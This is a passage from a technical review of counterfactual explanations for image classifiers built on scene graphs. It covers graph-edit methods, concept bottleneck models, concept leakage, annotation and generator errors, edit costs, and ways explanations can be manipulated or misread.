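| GIST | 57%, 29.6 edits | 38%, 28.0 edits | 79%, 32.4 edits |
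| GCFExplainer | 100%, 4.3 edits | 100%, 16.8 edits | 100%, 18.3 edits |

The tweet graphs have only about 20 edges each, so GIST's 32 edits amount to replacing the graph. Brute force often found a counterfactual with one or two edits in cases where CF² found none, although it sometimes ran out of time on the real data.

In the ring-or-house dataset, brute force always needed just one edit, but only 60% of these edits touched the ring or house itself. The other edits may reveal a weakness in the classifier, although Villia and colleagues treat them as a weakness of the explanation. Unless an added edge formed a similar pattern elsewhere in the graph, the classifier changed its answer while the pattern that defines the class stayed intact. An explanation that shows this is faithful to the classifier, and more useful than one that points to the ring or house regardless.

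Villia and colleagues also measured the share of smaller combinations of edits that leave the label unchanged, which is a strict form of the necessity test. A score of 1 means that no smaller combination changes the label. On the ring and house graphs, CF² scored 0.38 and RSGG-CE 0.73, which means that many of their edits were unnecessary. The test takes little compute on graphs because a graph classifier can label every smaller combination without an image generator rendering it first.

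CF-GNNExplainer was tested only on classifying single nodes. It succeeded for every node in three of four datasets, with one to three deletions on average. Labelling one node from its neighbourhood is a different task from labelling a whole scene, so this is weak evidence that deletions are enough for scene graphs.

The success of brute force should carry over best, because scene graphs are small. A graph in the dense Visual Genome set has about 7 objects and 9 relations on average. With a vocabulary of 50 relations and at most one relation per ordered pair of objects, a graph of that size allows 9 deletions, 441 relabellings and 1,650 insertions, or 2,100 single edits to relations. Two edits make about 2.2 million combinations, which is still manageable for a small network. Unlike the bipartite heuristic, a complete search would be guaranteed to find the smallest relation edit.

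It would also try (street, riding, man). One could allow only triples that occur in an annotated dataset, though this would exclude some rare but possible scenes.

The ranking of the other methods applies less well to scene graphs. The study represents edges only as present or absent, so it has no edit that changes "beside" to "riding", and it excludes graphs with several types of nodes and edges.

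### Edges with labels

Chemistry has a similar problem, because two atoms can share a single, double or aromatic bond. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, point out that most graph explainers can't distinguish these bond types. Their method, GDCE-I, can add and delete edges and also change the types of nodes and edges.

GDCE-I uses a diffusion model that learns to restore graphs whose node and edge types have been scrambled. For a given graph, it first records random numbers that would make the model rebuild that graph exactly. It then runs the model with the same numbers but with the other class as the target. A node or edge changes only where the new target shifts the model's probabilities enough to outweigh the recorded number.

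Bechtoldt and Bender tested GDCE-I on molecules that a classifier labels as mutagenic or not. When the classifier took bond types into account, GDCE-I changed the label for 77% of molecules, compared with 26% for UCExplainer, the only other method tested that can edit bond types. But GDCE-I changed the type of only about 0.6% of the bonds it kept. Its success therefore came almost entirely from other edits, so the experiment is little evidence of how well it would substitute relations.

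Bechtoldt and Bender also checked each counterfactual on a second classifier trained to imitate the first. GDCE-I changed both classifiers' labels for 63% of the molecules. Bechtoldt and Bender regard an edit that changes only the first classifier's label as adversarial and therefore unfaithful. This is a sensible check on whether an edit reflects a stable pattern, but it can reject a faithful explanation, such as an edit that exposes a quirk of the first classifier that its imitator lacks.

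A method's success also depends on the classifier it explains. C2Explainer changed 98.4% of labels with the classifier from its own paper but only 68.8% with the one that Bechtoldt and Bender used for every method. A method that scores well on molecules may therefore not score well on a classifier of scene graphs.

### Concept bottlenecks that propose their own edits

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. The second stage of such a model receives a list of named concepts, so a user can change one and see the new label at once. These concepts are part of the model's design, whereas Abid and colleagues had to find concept vectors inside an existing network.

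*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) trains a concept bottleneck model to propose the changes itself. In the paper's example, a knee X-ray shows a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and the model labels it as grade 2 arthritis. Removing the bone spurs doesn't change the label. When asked for grade 1, the model proposes a normal joint space and keeps the bone spurs.

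The model encodes the image as a list of numbers z and uses it to predict the concepts c and the class y. Another part of the network produces a second list z′ from z, c, y and a requested class y′. The same concept predictor turns z′ into new concepts c′, and the same class predictor labels them. Training rewards correct values of c and y, rewards c′ when it is labelled y′, and penalises distance between the distributions of z and z′ so that few concepts change.

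The proposed concepts produced the requested class in 99.0% of cases on bird photographs, 96.4% on sums of handwritten digits and 100% on simple shapes. The new model averaged 98.5% over the three datasets, compared with 94.3% for the best of four separate search methods applied to an ordinary concept bottleneck. Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals need not be the smallest possible. One can easily check whether they work by running the class predictor.

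The images of shapes also had a planted correlation between colour and class. In the ordinary model, changing the colour had an average effect of 0.17 on the prediction, about the same as changing the shape. In the new model, the effect of colour fell to 0.02. Training the model to propose small edits had changed how it classifies. This may be welcome in a new classifier, but someone who wants to know whether an existing classifier relies on colour would get the wrong answer from the retrained one.

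### Relations between concepts

The concepts in these models are mostly separate entries, as in a concept set. Several newer models add relations, though often not the kind found in a scene graph. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns a hidden graph of how concepts depend on each other, so that changing one concept can affect others.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCBM*, name three kinds of dependency between concepts: two concepts tend to occur together, one implies the other, or they exclude each other. These dependencies hold across the vocabulary, so a blue crown may make a black crown less likely on any bird. In a scene graph, "riding" instead connects a particular man to a particular bike.

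ReCBM gives each concept a probability and an uncertainty. It then makes a second estimate of whether each concept is present, based on related concepts, with more weight on those with low uncertainty. It moves the concept's original probability towards this second estimate, and moves it further if the concept's own uncertainty is high. It predicts the class from the revised probabilities.

Sui and colleagues tested how uncertainty affects counterfactual edits. For each correctly classified test example, they took the second most likely class as the target and reversed the one, three or five concepts that seemed most useful for reaching it. They made the same edits twice, once marked as certain and once as uncertain. The table shows how often the prediction changed to the target class.

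| Dataset | Concepts edited | Marked certain | Marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 1 | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Blood cells | 3 | 97.0% | 20.9% |
| Blood cells | 5 | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Birds | 1 | 18.4% | 5.3% |
| Birds | 3 | 48.6% | 16.1% |
| Birds | 5 | 80.1% | 29.7% |
| Synthetic | 1 | 19.5% | 3.7% |
| Synthetic | 3 | 99.0% | 30.9% |
| Synthetic | 5 | 98.8% | 91.1% |

For blood cells, the same three edits nearly always worked when marked as certain and usually failed when marked as uncertain. A list of edits for this model is therefore incomplete without their uncertainties. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Sui and colleagues chose the concepts by their effect when marked as certain. The model can also revise concepts the user did not edit, so an explanation should distinguish the user's edits from the changes the model made in response.

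Some models come closer to using relations within a picture. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a method that uses pretrained vision-language models and explains its predictions by relations between visual concepts. *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network that works directly on a graph of a driving scene. The graph's nodes contain only the type of object, such as a truck or a pedestrian, and its edges record distances, movements and relative positions. Since the edges carry most of the information, the network would be well suited to testing relation edits, except that it classifies each edge as relevant or irrelevant to an explanation and doesn't label the whole image.

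### When the concepts are wrong or carry something extra

The perception stage may misread the image. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows a picture that a model labelled "barbershop" because it had strongly activated the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture contained no such sign. Setting the concept to zero corrected the label. The counterfactual "without the sign, the label would change" describes the second stage correctly and points the user to the mistake, but it is useless as advice about changing the scene, which has no sign to remove.

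Relations between concepts can help a classifier recover from some perception errors. When Sui and colleagues reversed half of the concept predictions for blood cells, ReCBM still classified 76.0% of the cells correctly, compared with 13.9% for a version without the relations. However, they had marked every reversed concept as uncertain. A perception stage that detects an absent sign with high confidence would not mark that error as uncertain.

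A subtler problem is leakage, where a concept score carries information beyond the concept it names. Suppose everyone wears a helmet, but the perception stage gives "helmet" a score of 0.9 for people riding bikes and 0.7 for people walking. The second stage can then recognise riders by a score above 0.8. Setting a rider's "helmet" score to 0 does change the second stage's label from "driver" to "pedestrian", but the name of the edited concept would lead a user to conclude that the classifier relies on helmets when it relies on riding.

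*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this kind of leakage task leakage and defines it as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is mutual information. This means that the model's representation of a concept, Ĉ, carries more information about the class Y than the true concept C does. A concept score can also leak information about other concepts, and some models let information about the image bypass the concepts.

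A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic one and 0.002 for an energy-based one, each from a single training run. The energy-based model scores so low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. A better check is to change the concepts and see whether the predicted label changes. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), supplying the true concepts for bird photographs helped a model with richer concept representations less than it helped an ordinary concept bottleneck. This would be expected if more information bypassed the concepts in the richer model.

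One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, as in the hard concept bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the helmet example, 0.9 and 0.7 would both become 1. A scene graph has the same advantage if the second stage receives only the labels and no confidence scores or image features. Some information could still leak through the choice of label, for instance if the perception stage used "on" and "sitting on" for different kinds of street.

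These restrictions can reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* warns that forcing the class prediction to rely on the bottleneck alone can make it substantially worse. But *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that penalising extra information reduced leakage and improved accuracy compared with existing methods. Dominici and colleagues found no loss compared with a black-box model, although they measured how well the models rank the classes, which can hide differences in how often the top choice is right. The loss of accuracy probably depends on whether the concepts are enough to determine the class. Annotators can list the attributes that distinguish bird species, but a scene label such as "bedroom" may depend on lighting and layout that few scene graphs record.

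## Under what conditions do scene-graph counterfactuals fail?

A classifier that works on a scene graph gives wrong answers when the graph is wrong. If the classifier works on pixels, a wrong graph affects only the explanation, so the mistake is harder to notice. In *Choose your Data Wisely*, Dervakos and colleagues argue that an explanation expressed in annotations can go wrong only through its data, and that bad data are easier to fix than a bad algorithm. But the explanation a user sees also depends on the edit costs and how the program breaks ties, and bad data are easy to fix only once someone has noticed them.

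### Missing and overlapping relations

Dervakos and colleagues describe inconsistent annotations in Visual Genome, where a relation can be recorded for one photograph and missing for a similar one. If two photographs both show a man riding a bike but only one is annotated with "riding", the explanation may propose adding "riding" to the other, even though the man in it is already riding.

Such false edits could be common. Suppose annotators record each true relation with probability q, independently in each photograph. A relation that holds in both photographs then appears in only one of the two graphs with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% for q = 0.5 and 18% for q = 0.9. The graphs can also miss real differences. If the man is riding in only one photograph, neither graph shows it with probability 1 − q.

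*RelateAnything* (Neau, 2026) presents a model that predicts relations between given regions of an image. On PSG, a dataset with 56 types of relation, 78% of the relations predicted by one version of the model joined objects for which the annotators had recorded no relation at all. These could be mistakes by the model or gaps in the annotations. Haystack, another test set, helps to separate the two because its annotators also marked relations as false. When Neau counted every unrecorded relation as false, the model's average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for ranking true relations above false ones) was 0.035. When only relations marked as false counted, it was 0.56. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a missing edge is assumed to mean a false relation, although part of the gap arises because the second test had fewer false relations to outrank.

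Relations also overlap in meaning. Visual Genome's annotators wrote 36,549 different relation strings, and VG150, the standard benchmark made from them, keeps only 50. A man riding a bike is also sitting on it, and an annotator could write "riding", "sitting on" or just "on". An edit from "on" to "riding" may therefore reflect only a difference in annotators' wording. In one of Neau's tests, the model could choose from 19,103 strings. Its 50 highest-ranked relations per image included 13.6% of the annotated ones when the words had to match exactly, and 36.8% when near-synonyms also counted.

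Many relation labels also add little information beyond the object names. Neau tested a lookup table that returns the most frequent relation for each pair of object categories, without using the image. It gave the recorded relation for 68.4% of annotated pairs in VG150. An explanation that replaces a chair with a horse may also replace "sitting on" with "riding", but only because people use a different verb for horses.

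A user can detect many of these errors by checking each relation edit against both photographs. If the relation an edit inserts is already visible in the query image, the edit is false. A more thorough remedy is to have annotators judge whether one important relation holds for every ordered pair of objects. For 500 graphs with seven objects each, this takes 21,000 judgements, slightly fewer than the 26,044 in Haystack. Judging all 50 relations in VG150 would take about a million.

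### Errors by scene graph generators

Researchers usually measure a generator's accuracy by its recall, the share of annotated triples that appear among its K highest-ranked triples. A triple counts as correct if all three labels match and both boxes overlap sufficiently with the annotated boxes. Mean recall averages the recall for each type of relation, so rare relations count as much as common ones. For example, if a generator finds 81 of 90 "on" relations and 1 of 10 "riding" relations, its recall is 82%, but its mean recall is 50%.

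Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *SGG-R³*, compare many scene-graph generators at K = 100, all of which had to find the objects themselves. The comparison includes RelTR, which the Athens group used for the photographs of pedestrians and drivers. OwSGG, R1-SGG and SGG-R³ use large vision-language models, and OwSGG does so without training on scene graphs.

| Generator | VG150: recall | VG150: mean recall | PSG: recall | PSG: mean recall |
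|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelTR (2023) | 30.7% | 12.6% | not listed | not listed |
| DSGG (2024) | 38.5% | 17.3% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| OwSGG (2025) | 3.2% | 3.4% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| R1-SGG (2025) | 27.6% | 10.9% | 43.5% | 33.2% |
| SGG-R³ (2026) | 36.0% | 14.8% | 52.5% | 44.3% |

On VG150, even the best of these generators misses more than 60% of the annotated triples, and the newest has a lower mean recall than DSGG. Neau reports a higher recall (53.3%) and mean recall (28.2%) for RelateAnything at K = 50, but in that test the model was given the boxes and didn't have to name the objects.

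Scene-graph generators have the most trouble with rare relations. SGG-R³ finds 37.0% of the most common group of relations in VG150 but only 8.1% of the rarest group. For triples that never occur in the training data, no system in Feng and colleagues' comparison exceeds 9% recall on either dataset. This is a serious problem for explanations because unusual combinations are often the most informative. A photograph of a man carrying a bike would help show whether a classifier responds to riding, but a generator may well miss the relation or record it as "riding".

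It is unclear how much the image itself, beyond the positions of the objects' bounding boxes, helps RelateAnything judge spatial relations. On SpatialSense, a dataset with equal numbers of true and false spatial relations, RelateAnything scored 69.0, while a baseline given only the box positions scored 68.8. Guessing would score 50.

These scores only roughly indicate how often a graph is wrong. Missing annotations and synonyms make generators look worse than they are, while some scoring rules make them look better. Neau found that a widely used rule can give credit for several detections of the same object, and that removing this advantage lowered one published model's recall by 12%. Changing only the detector's settings moved the highest attainable recall on VG150 by 19 points, while the published methods on the leaderboard Neau examined all lie within 4.3 points of each other. Developers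 can also trade one measure for the other. *Modular Diffusion Models for Structured Visual Recognition* (2026) describes a way to favour rare relations after training, which raises mean recall but lowers recall.

Running two scene-graph generators and keeping only the edits that appear with both removes mistakes specific to one generator, but not mistakes that both learned from the same data. When Dimitriou and colleagues generated graphs for frames from household videos, they noticed missing details and biases that they traced to the uneven mix of relations in Visual Genome, the generators' training dataset. A second generator trained on Visual Genome would probably share these biases.

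### Features outside the graph

Even a perfect scene graph leaves out most of what a classifier can use. Suppose a classifier labels warmly lit rooms "bedroom" and brightly lit ones "kitchen". If the graphs contain only objects and relations, an explanation can't include the light. It will list the objects that differ between a photograph labeled "bedroom" and one labeled "kitchen", such as a pillow and a cup, and a user will reasonably assume that these affected the label.

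In *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations*, Dimitriou and colleagues present this omission as a strength. Colour, contrast and brightness don't mislead their retrieval methods, they observe, because the graphs don't record them. A kitchen is still a kitchen in greyscale, so they suggest that graph methods can agree closely with human perception. Ignoring colour is useful in a search engine, but an explanation has to reflect whether the classifier still labels the greyscale picture a kitchen. It may not, since Abid and colleagues' classifier recognised apples less readily as they turned grey. Dimitriou and colleagues also mention that pixel-level features may inform a model even when they mean little to a user.

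A user can test whether a classifier responds to something that a scene-graph counterfactual can't express by changing the query image in ways that leave its graph the same, for instance by darkening it, blurring it slightly or converting it to greyscale. The test doesn't require an image generator. If the label changes, the classifier does respond to something of this kind, but an unchanged label rules out only the changes the user tried. Mirroring the image is less suitable because it reverses "left of" and "right of".

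Another check, across the whole dataset, is to train a simple model to predict the classifier's labels from the graphs alone. If the model does badly on new images, the graphs probably lack information that the classifier uses, although the model may also be too weak. If it does well, the graphs contain enough to predict the labels, but the classifier may still use something that often occurs with the recorded objects, such as lighting typical of bedrooms.

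One remedy is to add the missing features to the graph, such as an attribute for dim light or a node for the camera angle. This works for features that somebody has thought of, but a texture without a name is harder to add. Each new attribute also needs an edit cost.

### Costs that determine the explanation

The edit costs come from WordNet paths, which Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge may not be the best measure of similarity. The paths work better for nouns than for relations, because many relations are prepositions, which WordNet omits.

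Dervakos and colleagues also place any relation missing from the hierarchy directly below the universal relation at the top, so any two such relations are two steps apart. Replacing "beside" with "next to", which changes only the wording, then has the same edit distance of 2 as replacing "above" with "below", which reverses the scene.

A single cost can change the explanation. For example, the query image shows a man beside a bicycle, and the classifier labels it "pedestrian". It labels two other photographs "driver", one of a man riding a bicycle and the other of a man beside a motorbike. Replacing the bicycle with a motorbike costs 2, because both are directly below "wheeled vehicle" in this hierarchy.

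| Cost of "beside" → "riding" | Distance to man riding a bicycle | Distance to man beside a motorbike | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | He would have to be riding |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | The bicycle would have to be a motorbike |

A user might set the cost to 1, the rule for missing relations gives 2, and a hierarchy with "riding" three levels below the top and "beside" one level below it gives 4. The classifier and its labels are the same in every row. The classifier labels the man beside the motorbike "driver", so it doesn't require riding for that label, but a user who sees only the first explanation would probably conclude that it does.

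To check whether an explanation depends on the edit costs, one can run the search again with the costs of all relation edits halved, then doubled, and see whether a different photograph comes first.

Better edit costs are hard to find. A text encoder can measure the similarity of any two relations, but Neau reports that contrastive encoders, which are trained to match text with images, give "above" and "below" a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, so replacing one with the other would have a cost near zero. Neau trained a corrected encoder that moves opposites apart and keeps synonyms together, which might supply more sensible costs. For their graphs of cough recordings, Dimitriou and colleagues assigned a high cost to every edge edit.

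Users can also set edit costs by hand, but this can hide a bias. If Dervakos and colleagues had forbidden changes to a patient's sex, as they suggest doing for changes from old to young, they would have missed the gender bias in the cough classifier. Forbidding an edit makes sense when the explanation is advice to a person, but not when it is meant to show what the classifier has learned.

### Too few images for the number of classes

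Each of the group's two Visual Genome sets contains 500 images, an average of 1.4 for each of the Places classifier's 365 labels. If every label were equally likely for each image, about 93 labels would have no images. Real labels are less evenly spread, so the actual number without images is probably higher.

With such a small dataset, the classifier barely affects the search. The counterfactual must have a different label from the query, but if labels were evenly spread, this rule would exclude an average of only 1.4 of the other 499 images. The nearest image with a different label will therefore often be the nearest image overall, so two scene classifiers that have learned quite different things could give the same explanation for most queries.

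The target class also then depends on which image happens to be nearest. In their experiment with 300 video frames, Dimitriou and colleagues show counterfactuals for several kitchens, and the classifier labels some of these counterfactuals "hall" and others "living room". Users therefore learn why a kitchen wasn't classified as a hall, or why it wasn't classified as a living room, without choosing between those questions. The nearest image can also be very different from the original, which makes the list of edits long.

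One warning sign is that the retrieved image is also the nearest one when labels are ignored, which means the classifier's labels didn't rule out any closer image. Another is a long list of edits relative to the size of the graph.

Choosing the target class in advance makes the question clear, but with an average of 1.4 images per class, there are almost no images to search. Grouping the labels into a few broad classes, such as "indoor" and "outdoor", puts more images in each class but changes the question. The best remedy is a larger dataset, which is more likely to contain a photograph that differs from the query by only one relation.

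Larger collections don't necessarily have better graphs. Neau used a vision-language model to annotate 474,000 images with 4.3 million relations, averaging nine per image, compared with 18 in Visual Genome. A program rejected relations that contradicted the positions of the objects' bounding boxes. It could reject "above" if the first object was below the second, but positions alone rarely show whether a man is riding a bike or pushing it.

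### Too few relations in the graph

If a graph has many objects and few relations, the objects largely determine which image is nearest. Such graphs are common in the random set, where one has 12 objects and no relations.

Dimitriou and colleagues report from their own results that when the query graph has few relations, images with more of the same objects make better counterfactuals. In the later comparison of methods, they describe a random-set query whose retrieved images all contain chairs and curtains but no other distinctive structure, and say that even a person would find it hard to judge which is closest.

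The explanation may still list many relation edits, because the program computes them after it has chosen the photograph. A user could therefore think relations affected the search. The simplest check is to delete every edge from every graph and search again. If the same photograph still ranks first, the relations didn't affect the choice. In the group's own comparison, the graph network and a method that used only concepts chose the same photograph for about three quarters of the queries.

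Dimitriou and colleagues deal with sparse graphs by selecting images whose graphs have many relations, as they did for the dense set. The explanations then cover only scenes for which annotators recorded many relations, and a user who wants to explain a particular photograph can't choose how densely it was annotated. Adding relations with a generator makes the graphs denser but introduces the errors described above. Weighting edge edits more heavily gives relations more influence, but it also increases the influence of every missing or mislabelled edge.

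### Ties, small changes and manipulation

Several images can be equally or almost equally close to the query, so a small change in annotation can change the explanation even if the scene, the classifier and the query stay the same. Suppose two candidates have distances of 10 and 12. If an annotator had also recorded a cat in the background of the nearer image, and inserting a cat adds 3 to the distance, that image's distance would be 13 and the other image would become the explanation.

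The choice of search method can also change the counterfactual. Dimitriou and colleagues compared a supervised network, an autoencoder and a graph kernel on the same queries. For a picture of a table with a cup, a phone, a cake and a newspaper, all three returned the same office-like scene. For a bedroom with a cat, the supervised network and the autoencoder returned a living room with a cat on the furniture, while the kernel returned a picture of a bed. The methods can even return counterfactuals from different classes, so their explanations may contrast the picture's class with different alternatives.

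Agreement between methods is reassuring, but users can't see any disagreement if a program shows only one image. A better program would show the five nearest images with their distances and mark the edits they share. An edit common to all five is less likely to come from one careless annotation, but it could still be misleading if the photographs have something else in common, such as a road in the background.

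Someone could also exploit this instability to manipulate explanations. Dimitriou and colleagues list robustness among the limitations they haven't addressed, and cite *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, a 2021 paper by Slack and colleagues. The warning applies to retrieval too, but retrieval doesn't search for a new input by following the classifier's gradients, so its weak points are different. When people write the graphs, an invisible change to the query's pixels can't alter the distances between them, so it can affect the explanation only by changing the query's label. If a generator makes the graph, the same change could also add or remove a relation.

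The labels are easier to exploit. Suppose a company knows that an auditor will use photographs from Visual Genome. If the nearest counterfactual for some query would reveal an embarrassing bias, the company can train its classifier to give that photograph the same label as the query. The search then skips it and returns the next nearest photograph with a different label. The explanation depends only on the labels of the query and its nearest neighbours, so changing a few labels may be enough to hide the bias, and the classifier can behave as before on every other image.

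Whoever runs the search has even more control, because they can remove a photograph, choose a convenient winner among tied images or adjust an edit cost. An auditor can use private photographs to guard against manipulation by the company, and can publish the images, graphs and costs so that readers can check whether the auditor manipulated the search. The two safeguards conflict because published photographs are no longer private. The auditor could publish everything after the test and use new photographs next time, but somebody would have to annotate them.

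### When common sense hides a bias

An explanation can include the feature that a classifier relies on and still fail because readers don't believe that the feature matters. Suppose the bedrooms in a set of images have televisions, the kitchens don't, and a classifier relies entirely on televisions to tell them apart. An explanation that turns a kitchen into a bedroom might remove the refrigerator and insert a bed and a television. Most readers would take the bed as the reason for the new classification and the television as a coincidence.

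Common sense helps people spot a bias when the edit is strange. Dervakos and colleagues give the example of an explanation that a dog's coat would have to be red for the classifier to call it a labrador. Anyone who knows labradors would suspect a fault in the training data. A bias is harder to notice when the feature seems to belong to the class or is too ordinary to attract attention.

Researchers can make the same mistake. When Dimitriou and colleagues explained the change from pedestrians to drivers, they used common sense to confirm the relation edits and dismiss the insertion of wheels as noise. Human judgment was a fair guide there because people had assigned the labels. But a neural network might well respond to wheels, for instance if they are easier to see in pictures of people riding.

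One way to reduce this effect is to hide the names of the classes. Dervakos and colleagues tried to guess the two classes from the most frequent edits alone. The edits from "bedroom" to "kitchen" were easy to recognise. The edits from "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office" removed kitchen objects, so they would have guessed that the original pictures showed kitchens. This surprise, unlike the edits that matched their expectations, led them to look through the training photographs, where they found studio apartments with part of the kitchen in view.

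If every bedroom in the dataset has a television and no kitchen does, "insert television" will be a frequent edit whether or not the classifier relies on televisions. Hiding the names wouldn't show whether it does. A user would need to see how the classifier labels kitchens with televisions and bedrooms without them. Such photographs are easy to find, but a user who has already dismissed the television as a coincidence has no reason to look for them.
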